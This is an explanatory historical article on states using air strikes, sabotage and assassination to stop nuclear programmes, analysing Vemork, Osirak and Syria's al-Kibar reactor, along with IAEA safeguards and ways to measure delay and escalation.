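# Enforcing technology bans by attack and sabotage: the historical record

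## What does it mean to enforce a technology ban by force?

Since 1942, states have tried many times to destroy another state's means of making a weapon so that it could not acquire one. They have bombed reactors, sunk a ferry loaded with heavy water, tampered with industrial software and killed scientists. Most of the targets belonged to nuclear programmes, and a few to rocket or chemical-weapons programmes. Fuhrmann's survey *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, which predates the 2025 and 2026 attacks on Iran, counts more than a dozen strikes on nuclear facilities or materials in countries that had no nuclear weapons. It also describes around ten attacks that governments considered but did not carry out.

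A government that sees a rival building something it considers intolerable has broadly five options. It can bargain, try to cut off supplies of parts, materials and know-how, sabotage the work in secret, or bomb it. It can also accept the weapon and rely on deterrence, as the United States did after China's first nuclear test in 1964. Governments often prepare several of these options at once, and the choice between them can be close. William Perry, US defence secretary during the North Korean crisis of 1994, later recalled that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it", but the crisis ended in a bargain. In 2007 Israel's prime minister asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor in Syria. Bush thought the mission would be militarily easy but declined because, as Fuhrmann quotes him, "bombing a sovereign country with no warning or announced justification would create severe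 blowback". Israel bombed the reactor that September.

Physical enforcement means destroying, disabling or seizing the facilities, equipment or people that a forbidden or feared technology depends on. It includes open attack and sabotage, which is covert damage by explosives, tampered parts, computer code or insiders. It does not include sanctions, export controls or negotiated regimes, in which states agree to limits, usually with inspections and with rewards or penalties attached.

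The word "enforcement" is misleading here because it suggests a law and a breach of it, while people use it for three different situations. In the first, a state breaks a promise not to build something, and the other parties to the agreement use force to make it comply. In the second, a state uses force to carry out an order from the UN Security Council. The American missile strike of January 1993 on an Iraqi enrichment plant at Zaafaraniyah comes close to this, since the United States meant it to punish Iraq for obstructing inspections that the Council had ordered (whether the Council had authorised the strike is a separate legal question). In the third, one state denies a technology to its enemy, on its own judgement and for its own safety.

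In most of the famous cases, the attacker was trying to deny a technology to an enemy. These include the Allied raids on occupied Norway, Israel's destruction of the Iraqi reactor Osirak in 1981 and the Iraqi raids on Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr. Enforcing a rule would mean acting against breaches whoever committed them, but attackers have chosen targets that belonged to their enemies. Fuhrmann points out that Algeria may have wanted a bomb and had no friendly relations with Israel, yet Israel left its reactors alone, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. According to *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2012), only two strikes between 1941 and 2012 came in peacetime, both by Israel and each after several wars.

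Some of the facilities were also not in violation of any rule. France had supplied Osirak for peaceful purposes and it was under international inspection, and West German firms were building Bushehr to make electricity. The Syrian reactor comes closest to an exception, because Syria had hidden it from inspectors, but Israel had never joined the treaty in question and did not go to the inspectors before attacking. So the attackers were mostly enforcing their own red lines, which were often stricter than anything the target had signed. The cases therefore provide a good deal of evidence on whether force delays an enemy, but much less on whether it can uphold a ban that many states share.

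### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack targets a threat that may mature later, while a pre-emptive attack targets an opponent believed to be about to strike. Politicians blur the two, usually by calling preventive attacks "pre-emptive", which sounds more like self-defence and has a much better standing in law. The RAND study *Striking First* (2006) separates them by motive. A pre-emptive attacker thinks war has all but begun and wants to strike first, while a preventive attacker thinks war is likely some day and would rather fight it while the odds are good. The US Defense Department's definition of pre-emption is narrower and requires "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". *Striking First* finds only one clear example of a pre-emptive war in a century, Israel's attack on Egypt and Syria in 1967. It classes the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive,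 although the US and British governments called it pre-emption.

An attack on a half-built reactor is nearly always preventive, since the reactor poses no imminent threat. Some cases are borderline because a distant threat can create the same time pressure as an imminent one. In 1981, Israel believed that the danger from Osirak was years away but that its chance to remove it would soon pass.

The difference also changes what an attacker has to know. Before a pre-emptive strike, the attacker mainly has to judge whether the enemy's existing forces are about to move. A preventive strike requires the attacker to forecast, years ahead, what the enemy will be able to build and what it might do with it. Mistakes in such forecasts are hard to catch, because a successful attack destroys the evidence that would have shown whether the forecast was right.

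### Two routes to a bomb

A nuclear weapon needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, whose atoms can split in a fast chain reaction. Getting one of these materials is the main obstacle for any state that wants a bomb, so attackers target the plants that make them and seldom the workshops where engineers would assemble a weapon.

Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235; nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), typical power reactors use fuel at 3.5 to 5 per cent, and weapon-grade uranium is at 90 per cent or more. The usual machine is the centrifuge, a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium very little, so a plant links hundreds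 or thousands in chains. Such a plant can fit inside a tunnel, and the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade is done by the time the uranium is fit for a power station, because most of the unwanted uranium-238 atoms have already been removed. Natural uranium contains roughly 142 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment there are 24, at 60 per cent there is less than one, and at 90 per cent there is about one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. A state that holds a stock at 60 per cent therefore has a short breakout time, which is the time it would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so.

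The plutonium route uses a reactor, where neutrons turn some of the uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. A reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but the spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water are well suited to making plutonium. Heavy water is water in which deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, replaces the ordinary kind. It slows neutrons while absorbing few of them, so a reactor filled with it can run on natural uranium, without enrichment. A large reactor is conspicuous and takes years to replace, which makes it a far better target than a hall of centrifuges.

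A nuclear bomb requires little fissile material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, that a 20-kiloton bomb needs 3 to 6 kilograms of plutonium or 5 to 16 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, depending on the designers' skill. An attack that leaves a few canisters of either material unaccounted for may therefore leave enough to make a bomb.

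### What the treaty and the inspectors require

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 comes closest to a worldwide ban in this field, and it bans weapons, not the technology behind them. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to pass weapons on and to negotiate towards disarmament. Other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. No article gives any member a right to attack another's facilities, and the preamble recalls that the UN Charter requires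 states to refrain from force.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections and accounting, together called safeguards, to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must give the agency a list of all its nuclear material and facilities, with design information. Inspectors audit the books, measure the stocks, take environmental samples, fix tamper-proof seals and install cameras. Their routine visits cover only agreed points in declared places, so they can miss undeclared work elsewhere. An optional Additional Protocol reduces this risk by giving inspectors information about the whole fuel cycle and access at short notice, usually 24 hours, to places where undeclared work might be going on. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with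 the IAEA*, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear arms had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force at the end of 2024, 47 had only the comprehensive agreement and four had neither.

Inspectors cannot physically stop a state from building a bomb. The IAEA describes safeguards as an early-warning mechanism and a trigger for other responses. Even accurate accounting gives no protection if a state can turn diverted material into a bomb before inspectors notice and governments react. Advocates of bombing often base their case on this risk. Their critics reply that an attack tends to end the inspections, which leaves governments without any warning.

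### Four measures

Whether an attack "worked" depends on what one counts as success, and one can tell very little of that from a photograph of bomb damage. Useful questions about every case are how much delay the attack caused, how it affected the target's resolve, how much outsiders could still see afterwards, and whether the conflict widened.

Delay is the difference between when a programme would have succeeded without an attack and when it does or would succeed after one. The first date is counterfactual and can only be estimated, but leaving it out leads to large errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state is on course for a bomb in 1990 and that bombers destroy its reactor in 1985, setting work on the reactor back four years. The same damage could cause very different delays to the bomb. If everything depends on that reactor, the bomb comes in 1994 and the delay is four years.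 If the state also has a centrifuge project that would deliver in 1991, the delay is one year. If the raid frightens its leaders into tripling the budget, so that they finish in 1989, the delay is minus one year.

The time needed to repair the damage is therefore not the same as the delay to the programme, although official claims that a strike "set the programme back" by some number of years often rest on little more than repair time. The programme may also have been making no progress towards a weapon, or its leaders may not have decided to build one, and then there is no date to postpone. The best estimates come from places where investigators later gained access to documents, sites and scientists. Any estimate for a programme that is still closed should have wide error bars.

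Resolve means how badly the target's leaders want the weapon after the attack, and how much they will spend on it. Budgets, staff numbers and secret orders are better evidence of resolve than speeches, since a leader who has just lost a reactor will promise to rebuild it whether or not he intends to. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that the effect of an attack depends on how far the programme has come. A state with little more than a research effort may find rebuilding too expensive and give up. A state that has mastered the whole fuel cycle already has the experts, the past investment and officials whose careers are at stake, so an attack may speed up its work on a bomb. She expects mixed results for programmes between these two stages. She offers this as a plausible hypothesis, and there are too few cases to establish it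 more firmly.

Reconstitution, the rebuilding of a programme after an attack, often happens in hidden, dispersed or buried sites, so it matters what outsiders can still see. Michael Eisenstadt of the Washington Institute expected Iran to rebuild this way, and concluded that an attacker might have to strike again in the months and years after a first raid, which requires knowing where the sites are. The IAEA had planned to inspect a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, but Israel began bombing that day. Seventeen months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. The agency's director general told the Security Council in October 2026 that it had identified no repair work at the damaged sites, but that finding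 covers only the sites it knows about.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that Iran's deputy foreign minister wants to keep inspectors out because he suspects they want to find out how well the American weapons worked. Self-serving or not, the objection has some substance, since the attacker can use an inspector's count of surviving machines to assess the damage.

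Escalation covers retaliation, wider war and harm to third parties, and its extent varies greatly. The Osirak raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian, and no war followed. The American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026, which targeted more than nuclear sites, started a war. It was still unsettled in early December, when CBS News' *Live Updates* reported an Iranian declaration that the Strait of Hormuz would stay closed. About a fifth of the world's oil supply used to pass through the strait.

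A tally of completed attacks may understate this risk because it omits attacks that governments considered but didn't carry out. India called off a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s, and Fuhrmann thinks the raid would possibly, perhaps even probably, have led to war. If governments skip the attacks that look most dangerous, the completed ones will make the option look safer than it is. The strength of this effect is disputed. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, studied attacks and serious plans between 1941 and 2000 and found little sign that fear of retaliation held states back.

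### The cases

The table covers attacks and covert operations against nuclear programmes. No government claimed the covert operations at the time, so the table lists the states that investigators and journalists generally hold responsible.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain, the United States and Norwegian saboteurs | Heavy-water plant at Vemork in occupied Norway; the ferry *Hydro* | Commando raids, bombing, explosives |
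| 1979–81 | Attributed to Israel | Reactor parts bound for Iraq; scientists in Iraq's programme | Explosives, assassination |
| September 1980 | Iran | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Air strike |
| June 1981 | Israel | Osirak reactor, Iraq | Air strike |
| 1984–88 | Iraq | Unfinished power plant at Bushehr, Iran | Air strikes |
| 1991 | United States and allies | Iraqi nuclear sites, including Tuwaitha | Bombing during the Gulf War |
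| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona nuclear centre, Israel | Scud missiles |
| January 1993 | United States | Zaafaraniyah enrichment plant, Iraq | Cruise missiles |
| December 1998 | United States and Britain | Iraqi weapons sites, one of them relevant to centrifuges | Air and missile strikes |
| September 2007 | Israel | Reactor at al-Kibar, Syria | Air strike |
| Discovered 2010 | Attributed to the United States and Israel | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | Computer code |
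| 2010–20 | Attributed to Israel | Iranian nuclear scientists | Assassination |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | Twelve-day bombing campaign |
| From 28 February 2026 | United States and Israel | The same three Iranian sites, among many other targets | Strikes within a wider war |

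## Has destroying one facility ever ended a programme? Norway 1943 and Syria 2007

The raid on al-Kibar is better evidence than the attacks on Vemork that force can stop a weapons programme, although people who argue that it can most often cite both as clean successes. Germany had given up on an atomic bomb before the first attack on Vemork, so the attacks cannot explain why it never built one. Syria never finished a reactor that could make plutonium for a bomb, and the raid may explain why. It destroyed a reactor that was almost ready to run, and inspectors have reported no attempt to replace it.

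### Vemork: four attacks in fifteen months

A tonne of ordinary water contains about 150 grams of heavy water, so producing heavy water in quantity means processing a great deal of ordinary water. Before the war only one company, Norsk Hydro, did this on an industrial scale. It needed hydrogen to fix nitrogen, and since Norway had cheap hydroelectric power and very little coal, it got the hydrogen by splitting water with electricity. Its works at Vemork, in a gorge near Rjukan, were the largest of their kind in the world. Heavy water was a by-product, which Hydro began to concentrate and sell in 1934. Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues (1995), in *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945*, trace Vemork's near-monopoly to cheap power and an existing factory.

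German physicists wanted heavy water as a moderator, the material that slows a reactor's neutrons. Graphite also works, and the Americans used it, but Germany settled on heavy water because it had seized the Vemork plant when it occupied Norway in 1940. The Nuclear Museum puts the plant's heavy water output at about four kilograms a day by the end of 1941.

In the spring of 1942 Britain decided to stop heavy water production at the plant. British officials knew the plant well because Leif Tronstad, a chemist who had advised Hydro on building it, had escaped to England, and contacts inside the company were sending out information. They knew almost nothing about what Germany was doing with the heavy water, but their own research was heading towards a bomb and they feared that Germany's was too.

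On 19 November 1942 two Halifax bombers left Scotland, each towing a glider. The gliders carried 34 British soldiers in all. A Norwegian advance party was waiting to guide them to the plant. Both gliders and one of the bombers crashed. Forty-one soldiers and airmen died. Some died in the crashes, and their German captors killed the rest.

Nine Norwegian soldiers made the next attempt on the night of 27 February 1943. Their leader, Joachim Rønneberg, later recalled that the intelligence was good enough for him to draw the site from memory. Local guides suggested slipping in with the evening shift and killing the sentries on the suspension bridge. The party refused because they expected the Germans to shoot the workers who saw it, and they crossed the gorge on foot instead. They got into the cellar through a cable tunnel and a broken window, and fixed about 4.5 kilograms of explosive to the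 18 cells used for the last stage of concentration. The explosion killed nobody, and all nine men escaped.

According to the Defense Media Network, the sabotage destroyed more than 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) of heavy water. The Germans repaired the plant within two months, but it produced no heavy water for five months. At its late 1941 rate, the plant would have made about 600 kilograms in that time, so Germany lost very roughly a tonne in total.

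The plant restarted sooner than the British and Americans had expected, and on 16 November 1943, 173 American bombers attacked it. They badly damaged the factory, the power station and the pipelines, and killed 21 Norwegians. They hardly touched the heavy-water cells, which stood in the cellar of a seven-storey concrete building. The Germans still gave up production at Vemork and decided to send the remaining stock, much of it still dilute, to Germany for further concentration. Fuhrmann attributes the decision to frustration with the repeated attacks, and the damage to the power station probably mattered too.

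According to Hydro's *The Heroes of Telemark*, the weakest point on the route to Germany was a train ferry across Lake Tinn. On 20 February 1944 three saboteurs blew it up, and most of the heavy water sank. Fourteen Norwegians and four German soldiers died. In all, the four operations killed 80 people: 41 Allied soldiers and airmen, 35 Norwegian civilians and four Germans.

### Would Germany otherwise have had a bomb?

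The engineer Jomar Brun calculated that Germany received about 2.5 tonnes of heavy water from Vemork and might have received twice as much without the attacks. That was a large cut in the supply of a material essential to German reactor research, but it had almost no effect on Germany's prospects of building a bomb. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that Germany dropped the bomb project by the autumn of 1942, after its physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years, by which time he thought the war would be over. By his account, Germany had already dropped the project when the gliders left Scotland to attack Vemork that November.

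Speer's memoirs are a self-interested source, but the low priority that Germany gave to nuclear research fits his account. Even with a higher priority, Germany would probably not have built a bomb in time, since the United States put enormous resources into its own project and had no bomb until July 1945. The attacks on Vemork did not delay a German bomb, because Germany was no longer working towards one.

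The attacks in Norway probably did slow a more modest project. German physicists were trying to build a reactor to power submarines, but they never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. Njølstad and colleagues think a shortage of heavy water was plausibly one reason, along with the low priority of the work and the Allied bombing of Germany, where the experiments took place. Nobody has worked out how much each contributed. A working reactor might also have given Germany radioactive material to use as a poison.

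The British could not have known most of this in 1942, and their decision to attack was reasonable given what they did know. The later operations are harder to defend. From the spring of 1943, British intelligence increasingly believed that Germany did not expect to have a weapon in time for the war. The bombing and the sinking of the ferry came later and caused 39 of the 80 deaths. The Allies went ahead because the reports might have been wrong or the Germans might have made a sudden advance.

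Grimnes concludes, in Njølstad's summary of his paper, that the operations were still crucial because they relieved the Allies of their fear of a German bomb. The intelligence record only partly supports this. As late as November 1944, nine months after the ferry sank, analysts found it "extremely difficult to form a definite opinion" on the urgency and purpose of the German work, even though the Allies had deprived Germany of most of the heavy water.

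### What stood at al-Kibar

Syria built its reactor in the eastern desert, near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province. American intelligence officials later said that nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea began "probably as early as 1997", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*, but they did not conclude that the building was a reactor until the spring of 2007. The best evidence came from the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, broke into it in March 2007 and took secret material from his computer, including photographs of the project, as Makovsky (2012) recounts in *The Silent Strike*.

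In April 2008 the White House said that the reactor could produce plutonium, that North Korea had helped to build it, and that the United States had "good reason to believe" its purpose was not peaceful (*Statement by the Press Secretary*, 2008). Syria said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles.

The American and Israeli governments both had reasons to make the evidence look strong, so the inspectors' work carries more weight. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) reports that the building's dimensions matched those of a gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site. Images taken shortly after the bombing showed what looked like a cylindrical radiation shield, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. The pumps on the river could cool a reactor with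 a heat output of 25 megawatts, and a pipe carried water back to the river downstream. A missile building would not have needed the pumps or the pipe. Syria said the pumps served a civilian water-treatment plant five kilometres away, but they were not connected to it until Syria laid a new pipe after the raid.

Inspectors also found particles of processed natural uranium in the soil. Syria said they came from Israeli missiles, but the agency thought this improbable given the particles' shape and distribution. The graphite and stainless steel were weaker evidence, because the graphite particles were too small to test whether they were pure enough for a reactor and the steel had other possible uses. The agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it.

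That conclusion has since become much firmer. Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and in 2026 its successor let inspectors watch the excavation of the site, where they found cooling equipment consistent with a reactor. The new government also reported a hidden store of about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, most of it in fuel rods, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities*. The IAEA confirmed that Syria had made the fuel itself. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor "almost completed" but cautioned that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged", as Murphy (2026) reports in *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*.

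### The American refusal and the Israeli raid

George W. Bush turned down Israel's request to bomb the reactor partly because he feared the political reaction. His advisers also disagreed about what the reactor proved. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, told Bush that it was part of a weapons programme, according to Ynet's *Ex-CIA director*, while CIA analysts feared that a strike would lead to all-out war with Syria. American intelligence had found neither a plant to make fuel for the reactor nor one to separate plutonium from the spent fuel. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a specialist blog, describes the failure to find these plants as decisive for everyone involved except Vice-President Dick Cheney. It asks why this reassured anyone, since the plants might have been in places nobody had looked.

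Inspectors confirmed in 2026 that Syria had a fuel plant, the kind of facility whose apparent absence had counted against a strike. The evidence on plutonium separation is less clear. Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes a location that the IAEA linked to "planned reprocessing activities", rather than to a working plant. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, said the full extent of the reprocessing project was still unknown.

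On 6 September 2007 eight Israeli aircraft dropped 17 tons of bombs on the building. According to Makovsky's account in The Jerusalem Post's *'New Yorker' reveals details of Syria reactor strike*, they killed between ten and three dozen workers, but a Syrian minister said there were no casualties. Syria had not yet loaded any fuel, so the bombs released no radioactive material from the core. The chance to bomb the reactor before it was fuelled would not have lasted, because American intelligence thought it could have started at any time, although weeks or months of further testing were likely.

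### How silence helped to limit retaliation

Syria protested the raid quietly and did not strike back, although Brookings' *Iran the Lesson of September 6*, a commentary published soon after the raid, called some kind of Syrian retaliation "all but certain".

Israel had planned for this. Psychologists who had profiled Assad for the Israeli army argued that he might let the raid pass if Israel did not publicly claim it. A public claim would have forced him to respond or look weak, but as long as neither government explained what had happened, he could treat the raid as a minor incident. Israeli officials called this room for manoeuvre a "zone of denial", according to The Daily Beast's *The One Where Israel Bombed Syria*. On 1 October Assad told the BBC that the Israelis had hit an "unused military building". He reserved the right to retaliate, but Hersh, in *What Did Israel Bomb in Syria*,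 describes his comments as muted.

Within days of the 2007 raid in Syria, newspapers carried anonymous accounts of a bombed reactor. Israel did not officially confirm the attack until 2018. The United States kept quiet for seven months, over Cheney's objections. When it ended its silence, an intelligence official told The Washington Times (2008) and other news outlets, "Our first concern was to prevent conflict".

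It is hard to say how much the silence contributed to the calm. Assad had kept the border with Israel quiet for years and may not have wanted a war in any case. He also had a reason to say little, since complaining about the loss of a reactor would have meant admitting that he had hidden it from inspectors. A government that has declared its facilities, or whose people can see them burning, has less reason to stay silent.

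Other governments stayed quiet too. The Arms Control Association's *Israel's Airstrike on Syria's Reactor* contrasts this with the outcry over Osirak in 1981, and notes that the lack of criticism continued after the CIA published its evidence. So ignorance of the facts cannot fully explain their silence.

The silence made the inspectors' work much harder. The IAEA received no intelligence about the site until the spring of 2008. By the end of October 2007, Syria had already removed equipment from the ruins, demolished what remained and buried it. Grossi thinks it "very possible" that the Syrians also set off explosions there to hinder an investigation. In 2011 the IAEA said it regretted that the information came late and that force was used before it could establish the facts. The silence also made the raid much less useful as enforcement, since a state that will not admit to an attack cannot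 easily present it as the penalty for breaking a rule.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

The 2007 raid in Syria destroyed the reactor but not its fuel, which stayed hidden for almost nineteen years. The fuel was natural uranium, which is of little use without a reactor or an enrichment plant, and inspectors have not reported finding an enrichment plant. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) describes several research and storage sites that survived the bombing but were mostly inactive afterwards.

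Syria could make fuel, but it had relied on North Korea for the reactor. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center brief gives such dependence as one reason a state with a young programme may not recover from an attack, since it may struggle to find anyone willing to sell it the technology again. According to an American intelligence document quoted in Mail & Guardian's *US says North Korea gave Syria nuclear assistance* (2008), North Korea kept helping Syria after the raid, though this may have been help with clearing up. But a second reactor would have required years of shipments and construction, watched by governments that now knew what to look for.

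Exposure therefore added to the effect of the bombing. From 2008 inspectors pressed Syria for access to al-Kibar and three related locations, and in 2011 the IAEA's board declared Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the Security Council. Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at blocking radiation, also provide a little direct evidence that work stopped quickly. Its Atomic Energy Commission had been buying large quantities, but after the raid it halted deliveries and left the rest of the order uncollected. The IAEA could not establish what the barite was for, but the commission would have had a use for it if it had meant to rebuild at once.

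The civil war that broke out in 2011 cannot explain why Syria did not rebuild the reactor in the three and a half years before it, so the raid and the exposure were the main reasons during that period. After 2011 Assad was fighting for survival and might not have been able to replace the reactor even if he had wanted to. Nobody can tell whether a stable and richer Syria would have tried again. The hidden fuel suggests that Assad may have wanted to keep the option of rebuilding, although keeping the fuel may simply have been safer than moving it.

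A change of government formally ended the programme. Syria's new leaders wanted to settle the nuclear and chemical-weapons questions they had inherited, according to an analyst quoted in Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026). They told the IAEA about the store in July 2026 and put the uranium under safeguards. In September the board declared that Syria was no longer in breach.

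### The single-bottleneck argument

Some programmes depend on one facility whose product they need and cannot buy elsewhere or soon replace. According to the single-bottleneck argument, destroying that facility makes the rest of the programme useless. Fuhrmann notes that Syria had one main chokepoint when Israel attacked and was not on the verge of building a weapon, and he describes Iraq in 1981 in the same terms. The Allies believed that Vemork was Germany's chokepoint.

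Al-Kibar fits the argument well because the reactor was the programme's only known source of plutonium and Syria depended on a foreign partner to build it. Large quantities of uranium and fuel rods survived but produced nothing.

Vemork fits less well. Heavy water was scarce and Germany had no other large source of it, but it was indispensable only because the Germans had chosen it over graphite. A state determined to have a reactor could have reversed that choice. Germany also had far more scientists and industry than Syria, so it lacked domestic capacity for only one material. The attacks denied Germany heavy water during the war, but the process and the site remained, and Hydro later resumed production. In the late 1940s France received seven tonnes of Norwegian heavy water, which the French physicist Bertrand Goldschmidt considered indispensable to his country's work on a reactor that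 could produce plutonium.

The attackers in both cases knew the building much better than the programme around it. Rønneberg could draw the plant at Vemork before he had seen it, but his superiors could not tell whether Germany was building a bomb. Israel had photographs of al-Kibar, but American intelligence could not find the plant that supplied its fuel. Not finding it mattered little, because the fuel was useless without the reactor. If Syria had instead been hiding a second reactor or an enrichment plant, an equally precise raid could have left it a route to the bomb.

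## Did bombing Osirak slow Iraq's path to a bomb?

Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak probably did little to delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought it closer. Like Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, Osirak was foreign-built, not yet running, and the country's only serious prospect of making plutonium when Israel wrecked it. Syria did not try again, as far as anyone knows, but Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. By 1990 it was perhaps three to five years from having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Whether Iraq would have got a bomb sooner with the reactor depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done without the raid.

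### From the French sale to the raid

Iraq had owned a Soviet research reactor since 1968 and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards. In late 1974 it began talks with France about a second reactor. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005) reports that Iraq wanted a gas-graphite model, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused to supply one and instead sold Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor of its Osiris class, along with a small training reactor. The name "Osirak" combines Osiris and Iraq; the Iraqis called the two reactors Tammuz 1 and Tammuz 2.

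Osirak's core was to sit in an open pool of ordinary water and run on uranium enriched to 93 per cent, which is weapon grade. According to the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, French staff were to manage the reactor until 1989, and France promised to withhold fuel if Iraq misused it. But in September 1975 Saddam, then vice-president, publicly called the purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon".

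Israel asked France to cancel the sale, and when that failed it leaked warnings to the press. On 6 April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor core in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, where it was waiting to be shipped. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of a history of the raid attributes the bombing to Israeli agents and says callers claimed it for a group that never surfaced again. The core was not destroyed, and the project went on. By the Arms Control Association article's estimate, destroying the core would have delayed the reactor by years. Bombs at the offices of French and Italian suppliers and the killing of three scientists did not stop the work either.

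The first fuel arrived in the summer of 1980. On 30 September, days after Iraq invaded Iran, Iranian Phantom jets bombed the site during a raid on a nearby power station, according to the Wilson Center's *Iran-Iraq War Part 1*. Baghdad lost electricity for several days, but the CIA thought the jets had hit "only secondary buildings" at the nuclear site, as Fields (2025) recounts in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*.

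The Iranian raid disrupted inspection more than construction. Iraq kept the inspectors out for several months, saying the site was unsafe. When they returned in January 1981, they worked at night under a blackout, partly by torchlight, and accounted for all the fuel. Some French technicians had stayed on site throughout and still had access to the fuel.

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, proposed attacking Osirak to his security cabinet on 14 October 1980. His deputy, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and whether a raid would succeed, and who expected serious political damage. Begin insisted on an attack, and he wanted it to happen before the reactor started up so that the bombs would not scatter radioactive material.

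On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s dropped 16 bombs on Osirak in less than two minutes. Eight of the bombs hit, according to The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear*. A CIA assessment, *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), found that the raid had destroyed the containment vessel and the control room, but that many components below ground had suffered little or no damage. The fuel also survived, and that November inspectors found nearly all of it in the pool of the small reactor, which the bombs had missed.

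Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate. The Security Council condemned the raid, and the United States held back deliveries of F-16s to Israel for a few months. Three weeks after the attack, Begin's party won an election. Fields traces the "Begin doctrine", Israel's declared policy ever since of preventing its enemies in the region from acquiring nuclear weapons, to the decision to bomb Osirak.

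### How much plutonium could the reactor have made?

Iraq could have tried to get bomb material from Osirak in two ways, and the simpler was to take the reactor's fuel. The fuel shipment contained about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, half of what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb. That threshold is cautious, though, and skilled designers might have built a bomb with what Iraq had.

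France had also taken secret technical measures against misuse, including irradiating the fuel beforehand, and told the United States about them, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints an introduction by the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents. Radioactive fuel is much harder to steal. It is not clear whether France ever told Israel about the measures.

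The other way was to make plutonium by placing natural or depleted uranium close to the core. Gruemm, the head of the IAEA's safeguards department, described the most productive arrangement in *Safeguards and Tamuz*, published six months after the raid. Operators would remove the reflector elements, which bounce escaping neutrons back into the core. They would then put 15 to 20 uranium elements among the fuel and surround the core with a "blanket" of more uranium.

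Ordinary water absorbs many neutrons, so a reactor of this type has few left for making plutonium. But estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have produced differ greatly. Most of the estimates in the table come from Reiter's survey.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year |
|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | About 1 kg, or up to 10 kg with a blanket |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | About 2 kg |
| France | About 4 kg |
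| Israel | About 8 kg |
| Gruemm, 1981 | 8 to 16 kg in the best configuration, using several cores of fuel a year |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid, 2004 | 25 kg |

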